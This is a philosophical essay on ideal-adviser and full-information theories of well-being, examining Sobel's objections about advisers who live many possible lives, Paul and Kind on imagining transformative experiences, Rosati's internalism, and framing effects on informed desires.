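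Two of Lee's other characters, Prof. Gray and Prof. Black, are equally expert on colour, but neither has ever seen scarlet. Gray sees only in shades of grey, and Black has never had any visual experience. By trying to imagine scarlet, Gray can know that seeing it is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. Lee concludes that Gray arguably has a better grasp than Black of what seeing scarlet is like.

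If Lee is right, an adviser could know something about what a life is like without living it, but living it briefly would not guarantee exact knowledge. After a week in each life, an adviser might know them only about as well as Ms. Scarlet knows scarlet after her first visit.

Someone who knows exactly what a feeling is like may not know when other people have it. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one full of coloured furniture and abstract paintings. Marianna now knows, in a sense, what blue is like, but she has never seen the sky and can't tell which of her new colours other people see when they look at it. Similarly, an adviser who had felt both loneliness and contentment would still have to find out how much of each there is in a monk's life. She might learn this better by asking monks.

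### How far imagination can go

L. A. Paul, who developed Lewis's ideas in her work on transformative experience, holds that nobody can know what it is like to become a parent before becoming one. Kind thinks that people can use imagination to learn what this experience is like, and many others that Paul considers out of reach. They do this through what Kind calls imaginative scaffolding, which means adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had. For example, someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out what hiking to an oasis would be like.

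She also doubts that scaffolding fails for any clear class of fundamentally new experiences. Someone who has climbed Kilimanjaro and used ice axes and oxygen masks has already had most of the kinds of experience relevant to climbing Everest, even though climbers say that Everest changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand. Similarly, a person who has loved their parents, their friends and a dog may be able to work towards understanding romantic or parental love.

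Kind attributes many failures of imagination to lack of skill or effort. She admits that she made little attempt to imagine parental love before she had children, and she compares people who give up within minutes to a five-year-old who tries something two or three times and then says it can't be done. *Learning to Imagine* (Kind, 2022) discusses how people might train this skill. Her examples of skilled imaginers include Nikola Tesla, who designed and ran machines in his head before drawing them, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who tested cattle-handling equipment in her imagination from what she called a "cow's eye view".

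These examples are good evidence that imagination can be accurate about machines and the behaviour of cattle. People could check Tesla's and Grandin's predictions by building the equipment and watching it work. They could not check this way whether an imagined feeling matched a real one, so Grandin's success doesn't show that she knew what it is like to be a cow.

Kind has less evidence about feelings. She reports that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before they had children, and all of them said they had got it more or less right. They may have, but they were already parents when they made that judgement, and they were relying on their memory of what they had imagined. Kind also leaves open whether someone who imagines a new kind of love reproduces the feeling itself or only something similar.

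Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Sometimes the details haven't occurred to us. Most people, for example, have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. At other times people trust their imaginations too much and ignore evidence that would correct them, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed person's reports of depression. Experience would quickly teach them the truth, but Arpaly thinks they could in principle have worked it out without experience.

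This diagnosis helps defenders of full-information theories, because if poor imagination is the only obstacle, idealising removes it. The idealised people in Railton's and Lewis's theories would think of the cold coffee and would not be overconfident. But Nagel's worry was about the experiences that imagination has to draw on, and greater skill at recombining past experiences does not provide new ones.

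Elizabeth Harman argues in reply to Paul that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or has seen a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, she may have known what becoming a parent is like. In that case she had already had the transformative experience, so becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. Whether an experience is transformative may therefore vary from person to person.

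Paul protects her claim partly by definition. If knowing in advance shows that an experience was not transformative for someone, then nobody who knew in advance can be a counterexample. Her answer also allows that a person can learn from one experience what another is like. An ideal adviser might then need a broad range of experiences, but not the experience of every life. How broad a range depends on how many experiences are unlike any others.

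### A wholly new sense

These replies to Paul are weakest when someone has nothing similar to build on. Someone born deaf who is considering a cochlear implant has never heard a sound from which to imagine others. Jackson's other example, Fred, raises the same difficulty. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees only red, so he sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time. To him the colours are as different as yellow and blue. He has tried to teach his friends the difference and failed. Jackson thinks that even with a complete physical account of Fred's brain, they would not know what the extra colour is like.

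Kind agrees that it seems unlikely anyone could imagine having an electromagnetic sense, but she doesn't entirely give up on such cases. She borrows Churchland's example of trained musicians, who can imagine an unfamiliar chord if told which notes it contains. Untrained listeners typically hear the same chord as one undivided sound. If colour experiences have a similar structure that people haven't noticed, Mary might be able to work out what red is like from experiences she has already had. Kind acknowledges that there are a lot of "ifs" here. The musicians have also already heard notes, which a person deaf from birth has not.

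Kind adds that if these cases are the only exceptions, they have little bearing on most everyday decisions. That is reasonable if the question is whether people can choose sensibly between ordinary careers. But a full-information theory also has to cover what is good for a deaf person considering an implant, and a CEV might have to address whether people should acquire new senses or live far longer than anyone has so far. Someone might be able to imagine several centuries of life by scaffolding, if it is similar enough to eighty years, or it might involve moods and attachments that nobody has yet had.

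## Can one adviser know what many different lives are like?

If an adviser cannot learn what a life is like by reading about it, the adviser could try living it. In his 1994 paper, Sobel looked for a way to do this for every life open to a person and concluded that none would work. He thought other philosophers had neglected the problem. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually have to rate how good each person's life is for that person, then combine the ratings in a morally acceptable way. Critics had mostly argued about how to combine the ratings, but Sobel thought it at least as doubtful that anyone could produce them.

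Sobel argues by elimination, finding fault with each way an adviser might come to know many different lives. In the report model, the adviser learns about the lives from descriptions. In the experiential model, the adviser lives through them, either keeping all memories intact or forgetting each life after living it and remembering them all at the end. Sobel adds that one person would have several ideal advisers, who might disagree.

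Suppose Ruth has grown up in an Amish community that has little contact with the outside world. She could stay, marry a neighbour and run a farm, and never learn much about how other people live. She could also leave at eighteen and become a nurse in Philadelphia. Ruth's adviser must know what both lives would be like for her, along with all the others open to her.

### Reading about the lives

In the report model, the adviser keeps her own outlook and receives an accurate description of each life. Sobel objects that her outlook will affect how she interprets the descriptions. A report might state that if Ruth stays, she will find it comforting that the community decides how she dresses. An adviser who thinks like a Philadelphia nurse will probably imagine this as an irritation that Ruth has learned to put up with. More detail may not help, because she will interpret it in the same way.

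An eight-year-old boy is in a similar position when his older sister tells him that he will one day like kissing more than football. He may believe her, and she may be right, but he still finds the prospect disgusting because he is reacting to kissing as an eight-year-old imagines it.

Anton Tupa, who defended a desire-based theory of well-being in a 2006 doctoral thesis, rejects this step of the argument. He thinks an adviser could assess a life flawlessly without taking up its point of view, because propositional knowledge is enough. This is knowledge that something is the case, such as that a church service lasts three hours. Tupa has trouble seeing how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. Someone might know exactly how it feels to sit through the service and still have no view on whether Ruth should attend.

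This is true, but it doesn't show that the adviser can manage without the knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a glass contains bleach may want to drink from it, even though that fact isn't evaluative either. Tupa's argument also requires that sentences can convey everything about a life that might affect what the adviser wants. Most explanations of what Mary gains when she first sees red count against this, including those on which she learns no new fact.

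A better defence of reports is that the adviser can correct for her own outlook. If the boy trusts his sister, he can ignore his disgust and expect to enjoy kissing. He can do this because he has only one future reaction to consider. Ruth's adviser might learn that Ruth would be glad to have stayed if she stayed, and glad to have left if she left. Both reports would be accurate, but the adviser couldn't tell from them which life to recommend. She would still need to compare the two kinds of gladness, and according to Sobel she would do so from an outlook of her own.

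### Living one life after another

In the simplest, serial version of the experiential model, the adviser lives one of Ruth's lives from beginning to end and then starts the next, remembering everything. She no longer depends on descriptions, but her memories change the later lives.

Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of an adviser whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would shock her only once. In every later life she would know it was coming, so she would not feel what the person living that life would feel. The same goes for a first kiss or the birth of a first child.

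Ruth's life on the farm is a harder case, because her ignorance of other lives affects all of it, not just a few days. She doesn't wonder whether she should have become a nurse, since she has hardly any idea of what nurses in Philadelphia do. An adviser who had already spent forty years as a nurse would milk the same cows and sing the same hymns, but she would know what she was missing, so she would learn what life on an Amish farm is like for a former nurse.

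Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument splits the serial model into two cases, depending on whether the adviser's extra knowledge changes what she does. Suppose she remembers from an earlier life that a barn full of hay will burn down one August. If she empties it in July, she is no longer living the life she was meant to learn about. If she leaves the hay there, she lives through the right events, but the fire doesn't surprise her and she may feel very guilty.

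Reordering the lives helps only a little. The adviser could begin with life on the farm, before she knows about anything else. But Ruth might also have been adopted as a baby into an equally isolated community of another faith. Part of what that life is like is never having heard of the Amish, so the adviser would have to begin with it too, and she can't begin with both.

### Forgetting each life before the next

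Sobel considers the amnesia model the most plausible version. The adviser lives one of Ruth's lives, forgets it completely, and begins another as though it were the first. After she has lived them all, she recovers every memory and compares the lives. Campbell likens this to a dream that seems real until the dreamer wakes up, remembers it vividly, and can tell it apart from her waking life. On the farm, the adviser has no idea that she is anyone but Ruth, so thoughts of Philadelphia don't trouble her.

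Forgetting also deals with an objection from Loeb, who pointed out that repetition can make people bored, bitter or indifferent. If the adviser has forgotten every previous life, each one is as fresh as the first, even if she lives the same one ten times.

Sobel's difficulty begins when the memories return. All those lives have now shaped the adviser's outlook, and suddenly recalling a life from that outlook may be very different from having lived it. She remembers how calm she was on the farm, but also thirty years of night shifts, the patients she saved, and perhaps several other lives in which she would have found the farm unbearable. The calm may now strike her as complacency. Sobel argues that her outlook might leave her unable to evaluate the farm properly, even though she has lived there.

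Campbell tries to make the comparison reliable by having the adviser compare only two lives at a time. The adviser, B+, is an idealised version of an individual, B. She can enter any life that B might lead from now on, as often as she likes, and forgets herself completely while inside it. In each comparison, the life she finds more satisfying gets two points and the other gets none. If she still can't tell which is more satisfying after repeated visits, she calls them roughly equal and each gets one point. The total scores give the ranking.

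Campbell uses points because two lives can each be roughly equal to a third without being roughly equal to each other. Suppose B+ can't tell which of lives X and Y is more satisfying, or which of Y and Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then has three points, one for the tie with Y and two for beating Z. Y has two points from its two ties, and Z has one. The scores rank the lives X, Y, Z, although B+ could not have ranked X above Y by comparing only those two. Campbell claims only that such a ranking would be accurate, not that it would be perfectly precise.

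He argues that this is already better than comparisons everyone trusts, because B+ can return to each experience exactly as it was. Even in a careful ice-cream test, someone who has forgotten the fifth of thirty-one flavours can't get the original experience back with another spoonful, because they have eaten more ice cream in the meantime.

However, B+ has an easier job than Ruth's adviser, because she only has to rate how satisfying the lives feel from the inside. The adviser in a full-information theory also has to prefer one of them. Satisfaction here means how good or bad a person feels on the whole from one moment to the next. Campbell calls this phenomenal well-being and treats it as only one part of how well a life goes. He accepts that B's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that B+ might rate it highest and still hope that B never lives it. He even suggests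 that a laboratory rat might be able to do the rating by pressing levers.

The scoring system also works less well for preferences. If every life has a definite place on a scale of satisfaction, B+ can judge X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X only by mistake. Preferences can form the same circle without one, because a person may care about different things in each comparison. Each life would then score two points, and the ranking would show a three-way tie between lives that the adviser never judged to be equal.

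Repeated visits don't fully resolve Sobel's worry about memory either. If B+ sometimes misremembers at random, visiting both lives many times will bring her closer to the truth. But she always judges after waking, and Sobel's worry is that her waking outlook distorts every memory in the same direction, so more visits would repeat the error rather than correct it. Campbell considers an adviser who is so obtuse when awake that he can't appreciate other points of view. Campbell replies that living through so many perspectives would wear down the obtuseness, and that in any case it would affect only the adviser's memory of the lives, not the lives themselves. He also thinks a person's traits take time to distort a memory, so an idealised memory and repeated comparisons should be enough to overcome the problem.

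### Must the comparison be exact?

Suppose B could become either a philanthropist or a sadist. Campbell concedes to the critics that nobody can simultaneously appreciate in full the philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and the sadist's delight in causing it, because fully appreciating either delight requires being inside that life. He answers that people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream, even though they can't taste both at the same moment. He therefore rejects what he calls "inflated demands of accuracy".

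The ice-cream comparison is a good answer to the demand that the adviser experience both lives at once, but a weaker answer to Sobel, because someone who has moved on to strawberry doesn't usually come to despise the taste of chocolate. The philanthropist who remembers having been a sadist might remember the pleasure accurately and be horrified by it. The horror doesn't matter for Campbell's purposes, since B+ only has to report how much pleasure there was, but it matters a great deal for an adviser who has to say which of the two lives she would want.

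Gwern has a more general complaint about accuracy. To show how hard it is to judge lives without ever erring, he suggests treating agents and lives as Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Gwern takes "is this a good life?" to be such a question, so no judge could answer it for every possible life.

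But the same trick would defeat any other ethical theory. A utilitarian might have to decide what to do about a planet-destroying bomb that will explode if a certain program halts. Someone who believes it is wrong to switch off a conscious being might have to decide whether a computer that claims to be conscious is telling the truth. Gwern concludes that if no theory can meet the demand, failing to meet it is not a defect specific to full-information theories. Once he drops the demand, he can even allow an adviser who has lived through the amnesia model to contradict herself at times. He adds that Sobel's arguments show at most that such advisers may go wrong, and that it would be very hard to prove that they will.

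Rice's theorem supports Gwern's argument less than it seems to, because it applies to programs that might run for ever. Human lives end, and a judge with enough computing power could follow any of them to its last day. His general point still holds without the theorem, because any agent can be mistaken about the facts.

A more important difference between the theories is what happens when someone makes a mistake. If a utilitarian can't tell whether the program will halt, one of the available actions still has better consequences, and utilitarianism still implies that it is the right one. In a full-information theory, the adviser's wish makes a life good for Ruth. If the wish comes from a distorted memory of the farm, the theory has no other standard by which the wish would count as a mistake. A defender could reply that the standard is what the adviser would want if her memory were accurate.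 But then there would have to be an adviser whose memory was accurate, which is the requirement Gwern hoped to drop. His reply therefore helps a procedure much more than a definition.

### How much can one mind hold?

The amnesia model also requires the adviser to stay sane. Suppose Ruth is twenty and will face only ten major choices, each between two options. That gives her 1,024 possible lives. If each lasts another sixty years, her adviser will end up with more than 61,000 years of memories, including many of deaths, divorces and lost children. Sobel thinks this might drive the adviser insane, and she would then be unable to advise Ruth.

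Perhaps any version of Ruth similar enough to speak for her would go mad. If so, requiring the ideal adviser to be sane, as well as informed and rational, would leave her without an adviser.

Gwern regards this objection, and several like it, as anthropomorphic. He thinks philosophers have imagined a human being with an extraordinary memory and then worried about how that person would cope, but that an ideal judge of lives needn't be so fragile. He applies the same criticism to Loeb's complaint that learning enough would take lifetimes. He isn't persuaded by Loeb's appeal to the laws of psychology either, because he sees them as only one of the many possibilities that the laws of physics allow.

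He is right that sanity is a weak basis for a claim of impossibility. Nobody knows how a mind that could store 61,000 years of experience would react to recovering it. A mind with that capacity would already be very different from any human mind, so human breakdowns are poor evidence about it. But the reply works by making the adviser less like Ruth. That costs nothing if the adviser is only a reliable source of predictions about Ruth. It may cost a great deal if the adviser's wishes are supposed to have authority because they are Ruth's own wishes, improved by information. (Sobel's objection that an adviser used to far better lives might think Ruth better off dead also turns on this.)

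Another response is to give the adviser less to remember. Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, calls the 1994 argument the most serious objection in thirty years to subjectivism, the view that things have value because people value them. Sobel defends subjectivism in the book, where he reprints the 1994 paper with a postscript proposing a way out. He no longer thinks it clear that a subjectivist must fit so much experience "into a single consciousness". It might be enough to compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing each with all the others.

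Comparing every pair of Ruth's 1,024 lives would take 523,776 comparisons, so leaving most of them out would considerably reduce the work. A different adviser could also handle each pair, so none would have to remember more than two lives. Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994 about building a reasonably detailed ranking this way, and says it isn't clear to him what changed Sobel's mind.

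Comparing lives in pairs reduces the burden on memory and the risk of madness, but it doesn't help when the two lives are hard to appreciate from a single outlook. For example, an adviser who remembered only Ruth's life on the farm and her life as a nurse would still know about Philadelphia when she looked back at the farm.

Sobel's other suggestion avoids comparison. What he calls an isolatable theory assesses a life by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has while living it. If the level of satisfaction is 74 per cent, that figure determines how good the life is for them, whatever their other possible lives would have been like. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends the related position that how someone would have felt about a life if they had never led it is irrelevant to how good it is for them, because what counts is how they feel about it while leading it. On that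 view, the nurse's opinion of the farm has no bearing on how good the farm would be for Ruth, and Ruth's preferences between the two lives do not settle which is better for her.

An adviser would no longer have to combine the two outlooks, which is an advantage. But the theory would give up the idea that made informed preferences attractive. If Ruth's life on the farm satisfies 95 per cent of her preferences, this may be partly because she never learned enough to form others. Bramble doubts that people's preferences about their own lives can be informed enough to have authority if they know little about the lives they might have had. A defender of isolatable theories has to accept that Ruth's contentment counts in full, even though it depends on her not knowing what else she could have done.

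### Which informed self should advise?

Even if an adviser could live every life and remember it accurately, Ruth might have more than one such adviser. People's outlooks change as they get older, so fully informing Ruth at twenty might produce a different adviser from fully informing her at sixty. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. If the two advisers disagree about whether Ruth should stay on the farm, a full-information theory needs a reason to favour one or a way to combine what they want.

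Choosing an adviser from one age looks arbitrary. Campbell considers the suggestion that a person is best qualified to judge at the end of life, when they have the most experience. In his example, Susan is fifty and might still become any of a huge number of different old women, so choosing the oldest adviser would give her many advisers instead of one.

Combining the advisers' wishes requires a rule for trading one against another, such as the voting and bargaining in the parliamentary model. Full information might instead remove the disagreement, but that needs an argument. Two people can know all the same facts about a job and still disagree about whether to take it, because one cares more about money and the other about free time. Ruth at twenty and Ruth at sixty could disagree for the same kind of reason.

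Velleman raised a related problem, which Campbell discusses. Nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a very different mind. There may be many ways to alter Ruth's mind to make this possible, and the resulting advisers may want different things for her. There would then be no single answer to what Ruth would want if she knew everything, even if everyone agreed to start from Ruth as she is this afternoon.

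Campbell believes his own model escapes both problems. If a life feels good to a certain degree, every adviser who lives it will feel that degree of satisfaction, whatever age they started from and however they became idealised. They should therefore all rank the lives in roughly the same way, just as people who had exactly the same tasting experiences would agree about which flavour was more enjoyable. In a footnote he admits that this depends on there being some fact about how satisfying each life is. If there isn't, the advisers may disagree again, and he knows of no adequate solution.

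Campbell offers some support for the assumption. People may hesitate to say whether an hour of playing catch with their son was more satisfying than a good Thai meal. But if we add a hair in the food, then a rude waiter and too much spice, the meal eventually becomes clearly worse. Campbell infers that both experiences were already on the same scale, but too close for people to rank. This is plausible for an hour's enjoyment. Even if it holds for whole lives, advisers who agree on how satisfying two lives would be could still disagree about which one to want. Both could accept that Ruth would feel slightly better on the farm, and one might still want her to become a nurse because of the patients she would help.

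### Limits of memory and limits of principle

Some of these difficulties depend on what human minds happen to be like. Humans can't store thousands of years of experience, their memories drift, and a person who recovered the memories of a thousand lifetimes at once might break down. These limits don't show that a better adviser is impossible. If they were the only obstacles, Gwern's charge of anthropomorphism would be fair.

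Part of what life on the farm is like for Ruth is having almost no idea what her life in Philadelphia would have been. An adviser who knows the Philadelphia life thoroughly cannot also have almost no idea of it. Even perfect memory and unlimited intelligence would not remove this obstacle, because the two states of mind cannot exist together. The serial model therefore fails in principle for lives of this kind.

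The restriction does not rule out the amnesia model. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what Ruth's ignorance was like, but doesn't have to be ignorant while comparing them. Someone who has finished a detective novel can remember not knowing who the murderer was, and can say whether the suspense was enjoyable. They may exaggerate how early they guessed, but an idealised adviser needn't have this ordinary fault of memory.

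Remembering suspense is an easy case, though, because the reader wanted much the same things from the book before and after finding out who did it. Ruth's adviser might remember the calm of the farm perfectly and still dislike it, because she knows it depended on Ruth's never finding out about a life she might have loved. The adviser could try to put that dislike aside and judge the farm as Ruth would while living there, but she would then be repeating the opinion of someone who knows nothing about Philadelphia. The theory has to specify which of these reactions determines what is good for Ruth, and a more accurate memory will not settle that.

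## Would an adviser changed by so much experience still speak for the person?

Suppose Ruth's adviser has lived all 1,024 of the lives open to Ruth, recovered every memory accurately and stayed sane. She knows far more than Ruth about both the farm and Philadelphia. But Ruth is twenty, and her actual past makes up about one three-thousandth of what the adviser remembers. Ruth has never been through most of what formed the adviser's character. If the adviser wants Ruth to leave the farm, Ruth could reasonably ask why that should matter to her.

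### What the adviser has to become

Rosati starts from the common wish of people facing a large decision for a "birds-eye point of view" from which they could see at once what each possible life would hold and what living it would be like. This standpoint would have to include all the points of view they would have while leading those lives. Rosati argues that an adviser who acquires all the traits and capacities needed for this may care about different things from the person she advises, who may then have no reason to care what she says.

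Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself has no empathy, an empathetic adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

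A defender can deal with the pie easily, because Railton's adviser considers what he would want in the actual person's position, where he would hate the pie. The tactless friend is a harder case. Her adviser knows that keeping quiet would give her no pleasure, but may want her to keep quiet anyway, because the adviser now cares about the friends. Allowing for the woman's tastes doesn't remove this concern. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted.

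The adviser might also pick up traits that the person would be ashamed of. According to Shemmer, Rosati argues that becoming fully informed changes someone's personality so much that nobody can be sure they won't acquire repugnant traits. For example, to know what it is like to enjoy cruelty as a sadist does, the adviser must have enjoyed it herself, and this may have changed what she wants.

Even harmless changes may remove something that the person's values depend on. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that full information removes help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Ruth might treasure her marriage partly because it is the only one she will ever have. An adviser who remembers several hundred marriages may be unable to value any marriage that way. Murphy compares such doubts with criticisms of Rawls's original position, an imagined situation in which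 people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Some critics thought these people were too detached from any particular life to choose anything, and others asked why an agreement between imaginary people should bind real people.

Ruth could object that the adviser is, in Rosati's phrase, "not really her", but Rosati doubts that this objection is decisive. Shemmer reports that Rosati doesn't think the adviser has to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser's reactions can have authority as long as her standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a bird's-eye view. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether she would be lonely in Philadelphia. An adviser who has lived there as Ruth can answer this, however much she has changed since. But if the adviser replies that loneliness matters much less than scientific discovery, she has substituted her own concern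 for Ruth's.

The adviser must also retain something of Ruth if the adviser's wishes are to be Ruth's in particular. Suppose a neighbour's adviser has lived the same thousand lives. If both advisers end up wanting the same things because their shared memories outweigh what they started with, it makes no difference which of them advises Ruth. Norlin points out that a theory can require full information and still allow informed people to differ, although people tend to associate full information with a perspective from which things look the same to everyone. A defender who wants the advice to be Ruth's own has reason to choose a theory that allows such differences, but would then have to explain how the character Ruth developed in twenty years could survive sixty thousand years of living other lives.

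### Must the person be able to care?

Ruth's indifference to the adviser counts against a full-information theory only if what is good for her is linked to what she can care about. Internalism about a person's good provides that link. It holds that something is good for a person in itself, and not just as a means, only if they can care about it. Kelley notes that philosophers also call this the alienation constraint or the resonance constraint.

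Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, gives an example that makes internalism attractive. Samia writes for a newspaper because she needs the money. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and doesn't seem to her to have any value. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. Hawkins also quotes Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to count something as good for a person if it could never engage them.

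It is unclear what "capable of caring" means. With enough changes to her mind, Ruth could come to care about almost anything, including counting blades of grass. Rosati therefore defends a stricter version, two-tier internalism, which sets two conditions for something to be good for Ruth. First, under suitable idealised conditions, and thinking of Ruth's position as one she is about to occupy, Ruth would have to care about it for her actual self. Second, the actual Ruth would have to care about what she would want when idealised. This second condition applies under what Rosati calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which Ruth need only be free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

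Suppose the adviser wants Ruth to stop praying. Ruth hears of this when she is calm, thinks it over, and answers that she shouldn't listen to someone who has lived hundreds of lives without God. The full-information theory implies that it would be good for Ruth to stop praying. Two-tier internalism implies that it would not, because the adviser's wish means nothing to her even at her most reasonable. So if two-tier internalism is true, the full-information theory is false. For Rosati, it would be enough if learning that her informed self wanted her to stop had some pull on Ruth, even if she did not want to stop.

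In *Internalism about a person's good* (2010), Sarch argues that philosophers shouldn't believe the view. He examines five independent arguments Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds. He agrees with her that the two-tier version expresses the idea best, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. A defender who accepts this can reply that giving up prayer may be good for Ruth whether or not she could ever be brought to care about her adviser's opinion.

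Sarch's conclusion would remove Rosati's objection, but it gives up the connection with people's own motives that made informed desires attractive. Without that connection, it becomes easier to say that friendship and knowledge are good for people regardless of what they would want, and there is less need for an ideal adviser.

There is some reason to think that the link between a person's good and their attitudes should be looser than Rosati's. Kelley objects that judgment subjectivism, a theory motivated mainly by the alienation constraint, implies that nobody can benefit or harm a welfare nihilist, someone who sincerely believes that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Such a person would presumably still be worse off with toothache.

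Hawkins loosens the link by distinguishing goods a person already has from goods they might have in future. For a good the person has, she requires that they respond positively to it, have a continuing positive attitude towards it, or at least would have responded positively if they had been aware of it. For possible goods, she requires no motivation in advance. Getting them may take new skills or a change of character, and people find it hardest to recognise goods they could have only after a great change. The best choice for someone may therefore be one they don't see as good at all.

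On this view, nursing can be good for Ruth even if nothing could interest her in it today, provided she would respond to it once she was a nurse. That is a plausible answer to Rosati, since plenty of people have come to love work they once expected to hate. But Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, and the farm meets it too. Hawkins decides which life is better by adding up the goods and bads in each, so the ranking doesn't depend on what an adviser would want. For a defender who borrows this answer, the adviser may be at most a way to discover which life contains more good.

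### Changes that the person would welcome

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the adviser's authority against Rosati's objection that full-information theories identify someone with their current motivations, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. For example, a short-tempered man may have an ideal of patience that conflicts with most of what moves him from day to day. Beaulieu answers that this ideal is one of the man's motivations, so a theory that starts from his motivations starts from his wish to be patient as well as from his temper. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so they don't deprive the adviser of authority.

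Calling the changes "beneficial" requires a standard. If what is good for the man is whatever his adviser would want for him, then the adviser's approval decides whether the changes that produced the adviser were beneficial, and an adviser corrupted by those changes might approve of them. Beaulieu's point about ideals suggests a better standard. The changes could count as improvements if they bring the man closer to what he already hopes to be. By that standard, an adviser who had overcome the man's bad temper but kept his other concerns would speak for him better than he does himself. CEV includes a similar condition in Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were".

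This standard permits some of the changes that the adviser needs, but not all of them. Nothing in the short-tempered man's ideals favours learning to enjoy cruelty. Ruth is a harder case for Beaulieu, because her ideals may include humility and separation from the outside world. By those ideals, an adviser who has spent lifetimes in Philadelphia has repeatedly given in to temptation, rather than been improved by information. Beaulieu could say that Ruth would drop these ideals if she knew more, but that reply relies on the informed judgement whose authority is in question.

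As Norlin notes, Rosati objects only to the demand for full information, since her own ordinary optimal conditions already include awareness of what information is available. Ruth might readily listen to a version of herself who had spent one year in Philadelphia and come home. This adviser would have changed less, and Ruth could follow most of her reasons, but the adviser would also know much less about what forty years of nursing are like. More experience makes an adviser better informed, but it can also make her less recognisable to the person she advises.

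### The same facts in a different order

Even if Ruth agreed to let a fully informed version of herself decide, there might be many such versions who wanted different things. This problem hardly arises in some of Loeb's examples. Someone who wants to see a man hanged would lose the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused, and it makes little difference how they find out. In another example, a philosopher is less tempted to become a lifeguard after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. The effect might well depend on whether the philosopher read a table of salaries or spent an afternoon with a lifeguard who couldn't pay the rent.

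The same facts can come to a person in different orders, with more or less vividness, and in words, pictures or numbers, and these differences affect what the person goes on to want. Psychologists call it a framing effect when equivalent descriptions lead people to different decisions. Requiring that someone have all the facts is therefore not enough to determine which desires count. Velleman raised this general problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), and Loeb raised it again in 1995.

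Suppose Ruth's adviser learns two facts about each life, and we can use numbers to represent how strongly each fact would move the adviser on its own. On the farm, the neighbours would rebuild Ruth's barn within days of a fire (+6), but she would have no say in most of the rules she lived by (−4). As a nurse, she would save patients' lives (+5), but she would spend many evenings alone (−2). If every fact counts once, the farm scores 2 and nursing 3. Suppose instead that whatever the adviser hears last counts twice. If the adviser hears about the barn last, the farm scores 8 and nursing 3. If the adviser hears about the patients last, the farm scores 2 and nursing 8. The adviser hears the same four true facts either way, but wants Ruth to stay in the first case and leave in the second.

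A careful experimenter would vary the order, as in Sobel's test of which ice cream someone likes best. Over all 24 possible orders, each fact comes last equally often, and nursing stays ahead on average. But if the adviser watches films instead of reading, the barn-raising looks magnificent and moves her 50% more (+9), while the other facts affect her as before. This puts the farm ahead, and varying the order doesn't change that.

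| How the adviser learns the four facts | Farm | Nursing | What she wants Ruth to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In writing, barn last | 8 | 3 | Stay |
| In writing, patients last | 2 | 8 | Leave |
| In writing, average of all orders | 2.5 | 3.75 | Leave |
| On film, average of all orders | 6.25 | 3.75 | Stay |

Averaging over media as well would require a list of every medium and a weight for each, and the facts about Ruth's lives don't provide either. The order of presentation can also have effects that averaging doesn't sensibly remove. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. If one order leads Ruth's adviser to convert early, she may interpret everything she learns afterwards as a believer. An average of believing and unbelieving advisers may not represent anyone's considered view.

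An ideal adviser makes no mistakes in reasoning, which protects her from tricks of presentation when two descriptions are plainly equivalent, such as "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies". An adviser who noticed the equivalence would react to both in the same way. But consistency doesn't determine how strongly she should react. If desires are what make things good for Ruth, there is no independently correct amount by which a rebuilt barn ought to move her.

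Sobel's reason for idealising gives the defender more help. If the point of information is to show accurately what an option is like, the theory can disregard desires produced by a misleading presentation, such as a film of the barn-raising that leaves out the sore backs and the long wait for timber. Even if actual experience is the best presentation, however, accuracy doesn't settle whether the adviser should review a life day by day or as a whole. Forty years of nursing may seem tedious when she recalls ten thousand shifts in turn and admirable when she considers what she achieved over all of them, and both impressions can be accurate. In the amnesia model, the order in which her memories return might also affect what she wants.

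A theory could instead count only those desires that would survive every accurate presentation. It would still handle the hanging and the poisoned drink, but it wouldn't settle the choice between the farm and nursing, where people most want an answer. *The view from manywhere*, a paper on economics for people whose preferences vary with context, focuses on a person's ability to confront the different judgements they may make about their own welfare, rather than on finding one authoritative judgement. Ruth could be shown that she would favour nursing after reading and the farm after watching the films, and then think about why. This seems a sensible way to help her decide, but it doesn't provide the single set of desires that a full-information theory needs.

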